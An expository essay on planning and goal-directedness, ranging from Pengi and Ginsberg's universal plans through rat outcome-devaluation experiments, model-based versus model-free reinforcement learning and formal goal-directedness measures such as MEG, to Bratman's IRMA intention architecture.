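Meanwhile, marker 3 tries the nearby ice cubes. A cube is suitable if it is standing still, if there is only empty space between it and the bee, and if the bee isn't likely to reach it first. Suppose marker 3 finds such a cube above and to the right of the penguin, with the bee further along to the right. Separate pieces of circuitry then propose actions, and others veto any proposal whose condition doesn't hold:

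| Proposed action | Vetoed unless |
|---|---|
| Move into line with the cube | The penguin is out of line with it |
| Run towards the cube | The penguin is in line with it |
| Kick | The penguin is next to the cube |

The penguin moves up until it is level with the cube, runs right and kicks, and the cube slides into the bee. Each action makes the condition for the next one true, so the sequence looks to an observer like a three-step plan even though the circuits don't store the order. If the penguin had started next to the cube and in line with the bee, it would have kicked immediately. If the bee moves out of the cube's path, the cube is no longer suitable and the attack stops.

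Agre's favourite example is a trick with two cubes. When no cube is in line with a bee, Pengi can kick one so that it stops against another, in line with the bee, and then go round and kick it again. Pengi makes the second kick because there is now a cube in line with a bee, whereas a planner would make it because it was the next step of the plan. Pengi would do the same if a bee had put the cube there. Agre compares this to the way the General Problem Solver reduced differences, except that Pengi does it in the world and not on descriptions, so it can't take back a bad move.

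Agre judged that Pengi played slightly better than he did, winning from time to time and usually putting up a good fight. He gives no scores. Chapman, an expert at the game, played in ways he and Agre could not describe well enough to build into Pengi.

### The case for improvising

In 1960 the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed that people act by carrying out plans, and that a plan is essentially a computer program. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) object that planning takes too much computation, and that other people and events soon make a plan out of date. They add that a plan for a machine that follows instructions mechanically would have to contain more detail than any planner could supply. And if the plan is to put A on B, something still has to work out which object on the table is A.

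Checking a plan during execution, as PLANEX did for Shakey, only partly deals with unexpected events. Suppose you are about to go through the kitchen door to fetch a pen. A check on the next step's preconditions will detect a closed door, but if there is a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen, no precondition fails and you would still follow the plan into the kitchen. Pengi, by contrast, regularly drops one attack when a better opportunity comes up.

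These are good objections to making a plan and then sticking to it, but they are weaker against planning itself, because a planner fast enough to replan at every moment would also take the second pen into account. Shakey's computers were too slow for this, but chess programs now replan on every move. Whether planning is too slow therefore depends on the size of the problem and the speed of the machine.

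Agre also claims that everyday life is almost entirely routine and that people get through it by continually deciding again what to do. He thinks this works because the world is mostly benign. For example, cups stay where we put them, and other people help to keep things in order. He admits that Pengi proves nothing about how people make breakfast. His evidence is his observation of ordinary activities, including his own walk to the subway.

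### Plans as resources

Agre and Chapman don't deny that people make plans. They follow the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who had studied people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she describes a canoeist who looks down at some rapids and plans to keep left, pass between two large rocks and then pull hard to the right. Once in the rapids, the canoeist has to rely on skill in handling the currents. The plan is meant to get the canoe into a good position for using that skill. On this account, people use plans as a resource in deciding what to do, but plans don't determine what they do.

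Suchman's example shows that a plan leaves most of the movements open, and that some other ability has to fill them in. But the plan can still be a cause of the action. If the canoeist had planned to keep right, the canoe would have gone past different rocks, so by List's test the plan made a difference.

### Counting circuits

Matthew Ginsberg, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued that storing a reaction for every situation could not work in general. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, considers an agent with *n* yes-or-no sensors, and assumes that every combination of readings can occur. That gives 2ⁿ situations. If the agent also has *a* actuators, each of which can be on or off, the number of possible rules for what to do is

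2<sup>*a* × 2ⁿ</sup>

With three sensors and one actuator, this is already 256. Now suppose that somebody builds the rule as a circuit of *g* gates with two inputs each. There are sixteen types of gate, and each of the 2*g* + *a* connections can come from any of *g* + *n* signals, so the number of different circuits is at most

16<sup>*g*</sup> × (*g* + *n*)<sup>2*g* + *a*</sup>

As sensors are added, the number of possible rules grows much faster than the number of small circuits, so most rules need a very large circuit. With 30 sensors and one actuator, most rules need at least 20 million gates, and each additional sensor nearly doubles that number.

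Ginsberg's example is stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 possible arrangements, and the rule must give an action for each. Nils Nilsson had found a compact rule, but only by assuming sensors that report how much of the word is finished and which block to move next. Ginsberg also imagines a baby who keeps moving the first block while he fetches the second. He might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the right choice could depend on almost anything, such as whose baby it is.

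He classes Pengi as an approximate universal plan, which sometimes gives the wrong action. He thinks this is reasonable for a video game, where speed matters most, but that such a program can't choose better actions by computing for longer.

### Penguins and fruitcake

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replies that Ginsberg's count applies to arbitrary rules. By the same argument, vision would be impossible, because there are far too many possible pictures, and businesses couldn't process their records. Real tasks have regularities that a small circuit can exploit. Ginsberg had partly conceded this when he noted that a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, and that planning too depends on the world being predictable.

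Chapman then wrote Blockhead, a program that uses 152 gates to solve a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies any stack of blocks it is shown, and he demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. Blockhead puts a marker on the bottom block of the model stack and finds another block with the same letter. If anything is on top of that block, it moves the pile to the table one block at a time. It then adds the block to the copy, moves the first marker up one place and repeats. The procedure is the same whatever the pile contains, so most differences between arrangements don't matter. The markers also record Blockhead's place in the task, and Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan doesn't allow for such a memory.

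This mostly avoids the objection to Nilsson's sensors, because finding a block with a given letter is a more general ability than detecting which block to move next. But copying a stack also has a simple recipe that always works, and Blockhead gives no reason to expect one for chess or for dealing with the baby.

Jonsson and Backstrom thought the debate had not settled the question formally, and their result in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* partly supports both sides. They proved that, for some families of planning problems, no stored rule can be small, quick to use and certain to reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is true even for problems in which no action deletes anything. A giant decision tree is enough if size doesn't matter, and if speed doesn't matter, so is a planner that finds a shortest plan from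 the current state, outputs the first action and discards the rest. So there is no general substitute for planning that is both compact and fast, though a particular task such as stacking blocks may have one.

### Ends that are out of sight

Pengi can always see the whole board. In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio objected that demonstrations of this kind use tasks in which the surroundings supply all the information the agent needs. They call tasks that involve absent or abstract things *representation-hungry*. For instance, someone who buys paint on Thursday for a fence they want to paint on Saturday can't be responding to the fence, because it isn't in the shop. It seems something in the person must stand in for it.

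Some philosophers deny this. Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin suggested in 2014 that imagining an absent thing is re-enacting and recombining past experiences. They argue that if seeing a fence doesn't require an internal representation, neither does re-enacting the experience of seeing it. Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, grants this for the sake of argument but maintains that their account would still not solve the separate problem of planning over time. He takes a representation to be, at a minimum, an internal state that is about something and can guide action. By that standard, a re-enacted experience that leads somebody to buy paint looks very much like a representation, so the disagreement may be partly about the word "representation".

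Agre's own position is more moderate. He objects to detailed world models, not to all representation, and he expects that a harder game might require Pengi to consult a plan, perhaps one in ordinary language. Chapman agrees that many tasks require making and using plans. In a passage on the website Meaningness, the two describe abstract reasoning as emerging from concrete activity, but they present how this could happen as a research question, and Pengi doesn't answer it.

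### The robot that shoots at blue

The writer Scott Alexander imagined a robot simpler than Pengi. It rolls along scanning its surroundings with a camera, and whenever the image contains enough blue, it fires a laser at the blue area. People watching it might conclude that it wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world. But if somebody fits a lens that swaps colours, the robot shoots at yellow things, leaves blue ones alone, and doesn't try to remove the lens. Alexander concludes that it never had the goal of reducing blueness and was only executing its program.

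One reader replied that saying "this is the program, so there is no goal" is like saying "this is made of atoms, so there is no goal". A program may explain how a goal works, just as optics explains a rainbow without showing that rainbows don't exist. Alexander answered that a robot with a real goal would defend it, for example against a hacker who tried to change it.

The reader's reply resembles List's answer to the argument from mechanism, and it works here too. Alexander's standard is too demanding, because the General Problem Solver did nothing to protect its goal. But the program's contents still matter, and the blue robot's program contains only a test for blue and a command to fire, with no description of a world with less blue in it.

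The lens doesn't reveal this. Another commenter described a robot that models the world as a simple grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and ranks outcomes by how little blue they contain. With the lens fitted, it would shoot at yellow things too, mistaking them for blue, much as a driver looking for the supermarket can go to the wrong place. If somebody gave both robots a pot of red paint and told them that paint covers blue, the second could use the paint and the information, but the first has no way to store the information.

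### Goals without plans

In the behavioural sense, goal-directedness doesn't require planning. We can predict Pengi's behaviour well by assuming that it is trying to kill a bee without getting stung, which is much easier than tracing several hundred gates. The blue robot is also goal-directed in this sense, as long as nobody tampers with its camera.

The structural sense is harder to apply to Pengi. If somebody moved marker 1 to a different bee, the penguin would go after that bee, so the marker represents a target and affects what the program does. Pengi can also work out where a sliding cube will stop, which is a small piece of a world model. But no part of the circuit represents a dead bee as the result to aim for. To make Pengi herd the bees into a corner instead, its designers would have to rewire it. Agre says they based its tactics on their own understanding of how actions lead to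 winning, so the goal of winning was mostly theirs. Similarly, the goal behind Block's chess table belonged to the process that filled it in.

Even so, the structural definition doesn't mention plans. A program could store the goal "no bees left", predict the result of each possible joystick movement one tick ahead, pick the most promising and then discard its predictions. A goal and a world model would cause every choice it made, although it would never put together a sequence of actions. It would have trouble with the two-cube trick, because the first kick doesn't kill anything. To choose that kick for its later effect, the program would have to look several actions ahead, which is planning, or have a programmer work out the kick's use beforehand and build it in, as Agre and Chapman did.

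## A rat at a lever and a mouse in a grid: testing for goals from outside

We can inspect Pengi's circuits to see whether it aims at a dead bee, but nobody can yet read a rat's brain that way. A hungry rat that presses a lever seems to do so to get food, but the sight of the lever may simply trigger pressing because food has so often followed. Around 1980, two psychologists at the University of Cambridge found a way to distinguish these possibilities by behaviour alone.

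### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then used injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to make some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for and the others ill after eating the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

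Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats also had no chance to learn directly that pressing was bad, because the illness followed eating in sessions without the lever, and the lever delivered no food during the test. They had to combine the fact that the lever brings this food with the fact that this food is now unpleasant.

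According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), the drop in pressing requires the rat to know that the action produces the outcome and to use the outcome's current value to decide whether to act. These requirements are close to the structural sense of "goal-directed".

Long training can remove the effect. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned food with 100 presses and rats that had earned it with 500. After devaluation, the 100-press rats pressed less, but the 500-press rats pressed as much as if the food had not been devalued. By this test, a goal-directed action had become a *habit*. But Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 that devaluation still affected their rats after extensive training.

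### Recomputing a value or looking it up

Reinforcement learning, the part of AI concerned with programs that learn from rewards, has two kinds of algorithm that behave like the two groups of rats. Both work with the *value* of a state, which is the total reward to expect from there on. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

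*U*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *U*(*s*′)

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′. The equation takes the action with the highest expected value. (A common version multiplies the sum by a number slightly below 1, so that rewards count for less the later they come.)

Suppose eating a pellet is worth 10 to the rat, grooming is worth 2, and every press brings a pellet. Standing at the lever brings no reward in itself, so the value of being there is 10, the larger of the two rewards. If illness reduces the worth of a pellet to 0, the value of being at the lever falls to 2, and the best action is grooming. A *model-based* system stores the probabilities and rewards and calculates these values when it has to choose. It is a planner, and a single change to the reward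 for eating is enough to stop it pressing.

A *model-free* system has no such model. It keeps a *cached value* for each action, a single stored number, and adjusts that number after each experience. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives the rule, which in its simplest form is:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The number in square brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between what the system expected and what it got, counting both the reward *r* and the value of the next action. The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the cached value. After training, the cached value of pressing is 10. The illness doesn't change it, because the rat isn't pressing at the time. In the test, with α at 0.1 and no food, each press lowers the value by a tenth, first to 9, then to 8.1. It takes sixteen presses to fall below 2, the value of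 grooming.

The planner also has to find out during the test that the lever no longer works. If it lowers its estimate of the chance of a pellet by a tenth after each unrewarded press, the two systems press this many times:

| | Food still good | Food devalued |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 16 | 0 |
| Cached values | 16 | 16 |

The evidence for a goal is therefore the difference in pressing for devalued and non-devalued food. Pressing alone is not evidence of a goal, since all but one of the rats in the table press sixteen times. Real rats seldom stop pressing altogether after devaluation, so some habit may be present alongside the goal-directed action.

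Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explain, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, why a brain might use both methods. Cached values need little computation, whereas a model makes more flexible and efficient use of experience. Henry Yin and colleagues also found evidence in the brain itself. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, learned to press normally but never formed the habit. Damage to a neighbouring part had the opposite effect, so that even rats with little training kept pressing for devalued food.

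A system with cached values is like the errand robot with the hand-written table, except that it fills in the table itself. It represents how good pressing the lever has been, but not the pellet that made it good.

### A goal the rat must taste

Even the rats that pass the test don't behave quite like the planner in the example. In the early 1990s Bernard Balleine and Dickinson let rats earn sugar water and then made them ill once. The rats later pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sugar water again in the meantime. Rescorla, however, found that rats pressed less even without tasting it again.

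In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) suggest that the effect of devaluing a reward on an action depends on how far the action is from the reward. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and rewarded them with sugar water. Half the rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately afterwards. The others received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the drink. In a test the next day without sugar water, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed the final action less than the others, but the earlier action just as much. A further experiment showed that tasting the sugar water again reduced the earlier action.

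Under the Bellman equation, the drink's lower value would reduce the value of both actions at once. But Balleine and colleagues think that a learned response to signals of food or drink affects the final action directly, while the earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned by tasting. If so, the rat evaluates an outcome when it decides whether to begin, but its stored evaluation can be out of date. A planner with an outdated utility for sugar water would make the same mistake. Failing the devaluation test can therefore mean either that the rat has no goal or that the experiment has not yet changed the value the rat uses.

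### A choice in two steps

Another experiment tests for planning and cached values in the same person. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, had people make two choices in a row to win money. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes the task with coloured screens. The person first chooses left or right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a yellow one, and each screen offers another pair of options. Each option's chance of winning changes slowly, so the person has to keep learning. According to *How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact on Decision-Making*, which used the same odds, a first choice leads to its usual screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other 30 per cent.

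The informative trials are the ones where an unusual transition leads to a win. Suppose somebody chooses left, arrives unexpectedly at the yellow screen and wins there. A system with cached values becomes more likely to choose left again, because left led to a reward, whereas a planner becomes more likely to choose right, because right leads to the yellow screen more often.

Suppose the planner now estimates a 60 per cent chance of winning at the yellow screen and a 40 per cent chance at the green one. The Bellman equation then gives an expected value of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 for going left and 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 for going right.

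People's choices showed both influences. Daw and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. They expected activity in part of the striatum to follow the prediction errors of a purely model-free system, but it reflected both kinds of prediction, in the proportions that best explained the choices. This makes it doubtful that the brain contains a separate model-free learner, though the two algorithms remain useful for describing behaviour.

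### People who don't form habits on demand

If long training can turn a rat's goal-directed action into a habit, it should be able to do the same in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that it did, in an experiment with 31 participants who pressed keys for snacks. De Wit and colleagues made five attempts to produce the effect, two of them close copies of that experiment:

| What people did | Shorter and longer training | What the experimenters changed |
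|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid shocks | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| Pressed pedals to avoid a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removed one earpiece |
| Pressed keys to collect pictures of coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Made some coins cost points |
| Pressed keys for snacks (two experiments) | One day or three days | Let people eat their fill of one snack |

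None of the five experiments showed that longer training led to stronger habits. In the experiment with shocks, responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, and responses to the other signal fell by 2 per cent. The difference between the groups with more and less training was too small to be evidence of an effect. In one of the snack experiments, the three-day group had pressed an average of 8,642 times and the one-day group 1,897 times, but both adjusted to the devaluation to a similar extent.

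One explanation is that people do form habits but can override them if they have time to think. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* supports this with experiments in which people had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Overtraining biased them towards the more practised set when they answered within about half a second to a second, but the bias largely disappeared when they had around three seconds.

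Other researchers think the snack experiment produces habits too easily. Studies by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues also found that longer training made no difference. But in both, most people kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten their fill of, even after one day of training. The researchers took this to mean that one day was enough to form a habit.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) think those people may have been pursuing a goal after all. They didn't have to eat the snacks immediately, so they might have wanted some for later, or they might have pressed because they were bored. A new experiment with 107 students used money instead of snacks, and students lost money if they pressed for the devalued outcome. Longer training again made no difference, but this time most participants adjusted their behaviour.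 The devaluation tended to have worked less well on those who didn't adjust, and some of them had misunderstood the instructions. A new analysis of the earlier data also linked persistent pressing to weak devaluation.

This seems a better explanation than a habit that reaches full strength in a day. It also shows that the test can detect a goal only if the person was pursuing the outcome that the experimenter spoiled. Somebody who presses for a snack to take home will appear to have a habit, although a planner with the same goal would press too.

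Another test leaves the reward as good as before but changes what the action does, so that pressing now prevents the reward from being delivered. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test also failed to reveal the expected habits in people.

### Learning from reward and acting for reasons

The philosopher Patrick Butlin applies the distinction between planning and cached values to machines in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024). He concludes that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Those that also search forwards through a model of their environment are capable of a richer form of agency, which he thinks we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

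This puts a system with cached values in an intermediate position. It doesn't represent the outcome, but it tends to repeat an action *because* of what the action has led to, whereas Pengi repeats its tactics because Agre and Chapman wired them in. The devaluation test shows why we might still not say that such a system acts for a reason. If the rat knows the food has become worthless but keeps pressing as much as before, then getting food is no longer its reason for pressing, whatever caused the habit.

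The delivery planner is harder to classify because it searches forwards through a model but has never learned anything from reward. If a programmer removed the parcel from its goal, the truck would stay at the depot, so the planner would pass a devaluation test. Anyone who thinks minimal agency requires a history of learning must still deny that the planner qualifies. It is hard to see why that history should matter, though, since two planners with the same goal and model would make the same choice for the same reason, even if only one had learned its model.

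### Agents and devices

In experiments like these, someone must decide in advance which outcome to spoil. Several researchers have tried to define goal-directedness so that one can calculate it from a system's behaviour.

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, in *Agents and Devices* (2018), compare two ways to describe a system. To describe it as a *device* is to give a rule that takes its inputs to its outputs. To describe it as an *agent* is to give the function that it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the odds between them:

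P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(agent) / P(device)] × [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)]

According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal and otherwise acts at random. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese may be on either side. If an agent that wants cheese moves at random one time in ten, it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.95. The probability that it does so ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. For a device that always moves at random, the probability is 1 in 1,024, which is about 600 times smaller.

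But if we assume a device with the rule "cheese left, go left; cheese right, go right", we can predict all ten moves with certainty. The result then depends on how probable we considered each description beforehand. Orseau and colleagues give a higher prior probability to goals with short descriptions. In a large maze, "it goes to the cheese" may be much shorter than a rule for every position, but with only two possible moves it is hardly any shorter.

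### Would it adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (2023), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a mouse that wanted cheese would change its moves if going left began to take it to the right-hand square. Levine's thermostat does not adapt and keeps switching on an air conditioner in a cold room.

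The definition describes what psychologists test when they make pressing the lever prevent the reward, but it leaves open what counts as adapting. A planner can respond as soon as it has information about the change, whereas a system with cached values responds only after it has experienced the new results. Both are agents if retraining counts as adapting; otherwise only the planner is, and the definition gives the same result as the devaluation test.

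Kenton and colleagues state the definition in terms of a causal graph. Some variables in the graph stand for particular events, such as a move, and others for the mechanisms that produce them, such as the mouse's policy. MacDermott and colleagues point out that someone has to label the two kinds of variable by hand, and that the definition gives only a yes-or-no answer.

### Scoring a mouse with two moves

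MacDermott and colleagues instead score a system by how much ascribing a goal to it helps to predict its behaviour, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. They call this score *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

The calculation for the mouse begins with three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. Next we propose a utility, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. We then need to know what behaviour this utility predicts. Assuming that the mouse always makes the best move would rule out a mouse that wants cheese but makes mistakes. So for every possible level of success, the method takes the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. *Entropy* is a measure of this randomness. In the example, these policies go towards the cheese with probability

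*e*<sup>β</sup> / (*e*<sup>β</sup> + *e*<sup>−β</sup>)

where β measures competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows the probability approaches 1. A negative β describes a mouse that avoids the cheese.

The score is the average advantage of the best of these predictions over a random guess. If *q* is the predicted probability of the move that the mouse makes, then

MEG = max<sub>β</sub> average(ln *q*) − ln ½

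The results are in *nats*, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms:

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Average of ln *q* for the best prediction | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always | ln 1 = 0 | 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 |
| 80 per cent of the time | 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 | −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 |
| At random | ln ½ = −0.69 | −0.69 + 0.69 = 0 |

The score of 0.69 is ln 2, the maximum for a choice between two moves. It measures how much evidence each move provides for the goal over chance. A mouse that always goes to the cheese doubles the odds with every move, so ten moves multiply them by 1,024. Ten typical moves by the mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time multiply them by only about 7.

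The score doesn't depend on the units of utility, so a mouse gets the same result if cheese is worth 100 instead of 1. It is zero for anything the mouse cannot affect. A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure tests whether the mouse's success rate is likely to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to happen by chance as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign in such cases.

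When we don't know which utility to test, the method scores every utility in a class and keeps the highest score. The class must be limited, because Shah's construction gives any mouse that follows a fixed rule the maximum score for some utility that depends on its own moves. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by using only utilities that depend on other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

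They also tried the measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, in which a player had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes blew it off course. The score fell towards zero as they made the player's moves more random. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four along each edge, and calculated the best policy for each target. The score for reaching the target fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of a goal. But the highest score for *any* goal stayed high. The player always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the goal they had optimised it for.

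MEG also can't distinguish a weak goal from limited ability. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 whether it has a poor sense of smell or only a mild interest in cheese. In later work on language models, Tom Everitt and colleagues estimate a system's abilities, then compare its performance on a task with the best those abilities would allow.

The score also doesn't distinguish a planner from a table with the same moves. During training, a rat that presses the lever for the food and one that presses out of habit can have the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers only situations in which somebody has observed the system. They suggest that looking at how it responds to changes might separate its true goals from goals that merely fit its observed behaviour, and spoiling the rat's food is one such change.

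### No cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard use the mouse to argue against such measures. They first take away the cheese. No route is then better than any other, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese optimally. They conclude that, without further qualification, a mouse would count as directed at anything it cannot influence. They make the same point with a stone that cannot move and with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

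This is a fair objection to the informal definition, which requires only that the goal predict the behaviour well. But the formula gives all three cases a score of zero, because assuming the goal predicts the behaviour no better than guessing does. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this for the missing cheese, but reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true, but it isn't a problem if we read the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues do, because a mouse in a world without cheese provides no evidence about whether it wants cheese.

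The case does show a limit of the measure, since a mouse that searches hard for cheese that isn't there still scores zero. We can partly repair this by considering other situations. Suppose the cheese is on the left, on the right or absent, each a third of the time, and the mouse always finds it when it can. The score is then two thirds of ln 2, or 0.46, but how the mouse behaves when there is no cheese makes no difference to it. The structural sense of "goal-directed" handles this case better, as it does the impossible walk across Königsberg's bridges.

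### Which cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what exactly the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese or any piece, cheese now or cheese later, or not to be hungry. The same behaviour often fits many such goals.

Suppose a mouse has three moves, one leading to cheddar, one to brie and one to nothing. If the cheddar is always on the left, a mouse that seeks cheddar and a mouse that always turns left behave identically. Both score ln 3, or 1.10, for cheddar and ln 1.5, or 0.41, for cheese of any kind. As with the cliff, the narrower goal fits better. If we now swap the two cheeses at random, the scores separate:

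| Mouse | Score for cheddar | Score for any cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheddar | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Always turns left | 0.06 | 0.41 |

So the measure can distinguish specific goals from more general ones if the experimenter varies the right thing. Adams and Dickinson's experiment did something similar. Their rats pressed the lever less after developing an aversion to the food they had worked for than after developing one to the free food, so they weren't simply pressing for food in general.

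Swapping the cheeses doesn't show whether the mouse wants cheddar or anything that smells like cheddar. Another test could, but there would always be a further distinction to test. MEG also has trouble with goals that lie further ahead. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, its score for cheese is at least as high as its score for relieving hunger, so the score alone can't show that the cheese was only a means. Feeding the mouse beforehand might show this, and some psychologists devalue food that way.

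The problem of grain arises whenever we attribute goals, including to other people. Someone who presses a key for a snack may want that snack, any snack, or the experimenter's approval. We usually work out which by asking, or by seeing what the person does when they can get one without the others. With a planner, we can answer some of these questions by reading its code, since the delivery planner's goal refers to the parcel and not to the customer's satisfaction.

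### Two mice

In Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation, two mice smell the same cheese, and each decides where to go while observing the other's decision. Each mouse's move affects the other's, so a diagram of the causes contains a loop, which the models behind MEG don't allow. Game theory offers ways to deal with this, but the calculations grow exponentially and require assumptions about whether the mice cooperate or compete.

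This objection applies only to the formal models. Two mice cannot each base a move on one the other hasn't finished making, so dividing the episode into shorter steps would remove the circle, though it would make the model larger. One can also treat the other mouse as part of the surroundings, much as a chess program uses an assumed rule for its opponent's replies. The calculation may still take too long in practice, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method could become intractable in complicated settings.

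The two mice also raise a problem that faster computers would not solve. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing as part of a clever plan to get it, or it may be trying to reach the cheese with a bad sense of smell. Either explanation can fit its behaviour, depending on what we assume it believes. People watching a poker player have the same trouble telling a bluff from a mistake.

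### Relative to a model

These cases are partly why Rajcic and Søgaard regard a score as a fact about how well a model fits a system, not about the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this, accepting that the result depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the variables leave out cheese, a mouse whose goal is cheese may score close to zero.

Although the score depends on a model, it isn't a matter of opinion, because two observers who use the same variables and watch the same mouse will both calculate 0.19. They can also test the model by moving the cheese, since a model that leaves cheese out will then predict badly. But no calculation can guarantee that somebody has thought of the right variables. Adams and Dickinson knew which food their rats had earned, so they knew what to spoil. With an unfamiliar animal or machine, a researcher would have to guess what might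 matter to it before running any of these tests.

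## IRMA and the Tileworld: intentions as commitments

The devaluation test can show that a rat presses a lever because it wants the food, but not that the rat decided beforehand to press. People often make decisions in advance. Someone who decides on Monday to take a train on Friday will work out which train to catch and turn down a conflicting lunch invitation, without reconsidering every morning whether to travel. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around such decisions in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A year later, he and two AI researchers used it to design a planning agent.

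### What an intention adds to a desire

Bratman thinks that an account based only on beliefs and desires leaves out what happens when someone makes up their mind. A desire only counts for or against an action. There is nothing wrong with wanting both to travel on Friday and to be at home for lunch that day. But it is a mistake to intend both while knowing that they clash, because an intention settles what to do.

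An intention is not a belief about one's future conduct either. People can believe that they will oversleep without intending to. Bratman also thinks that an absent-minded cyclist can intend to stop at the bookshop on the way home while doubting that they will remember. (David Velleman disagrees, and treats an intention as a special kind of belief about what one is going to do.)

An intention shapes a person's later thinking in two ways. The person has to work out how to achieve it, such as how to get to the station, and it rules out incompatible options. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, explain why an agent with limited computing power needs both effects. Weighing every available option takes time, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change and spoil the result. Intentions reduce this work by settling some questions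 in advance.

For this to work, intentions must be fairly stable, since an agent that constantly reopens its plans saves nothing. They should also be partial, because the agent can't foresee the details. For example, someone can plan to buy a book and decide later how to pay. A plan to spend all their cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not with a plan that leaves the payment method open.

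### The parts of IRMA

The design is called IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It keeps the recipes that an agent knows separate from the plans that it has adopted, and passes options through several components:

- The *means-end reasoner* looks for gaps in the adopted plans and proposes ways to fill them.
- The *opportunity analyser* proposes options when the agent's surroundings change.
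- The *compatibility filter* checks each proposed option against the adopted plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation.
- The *filter override* looks for options that are worth considering even if they conflict with a plan. If it finds one, the agent reconsiders the conflicting part of the plan.
- *Deliberation* weighs the remaining options, and the agent adds the result to its plans as a new intention.

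The filter saves time only if it runs much faster than deliberation. One suggestion is to have it check only whether two actions overlap in time and place. Such a filter can be "leaky" and let through some incompatible options, or "clogged" and block some compatible ones.

### Rosie and the contrast control

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with an imaginary repair robot called Rosie. Rosie has to fix a terminal with a blank screen. Picture tubes often burn out, so it adopts a plan to replace the tube and brings a new one. When it arrives, it finds that somebody has turned the contrast all the way down.

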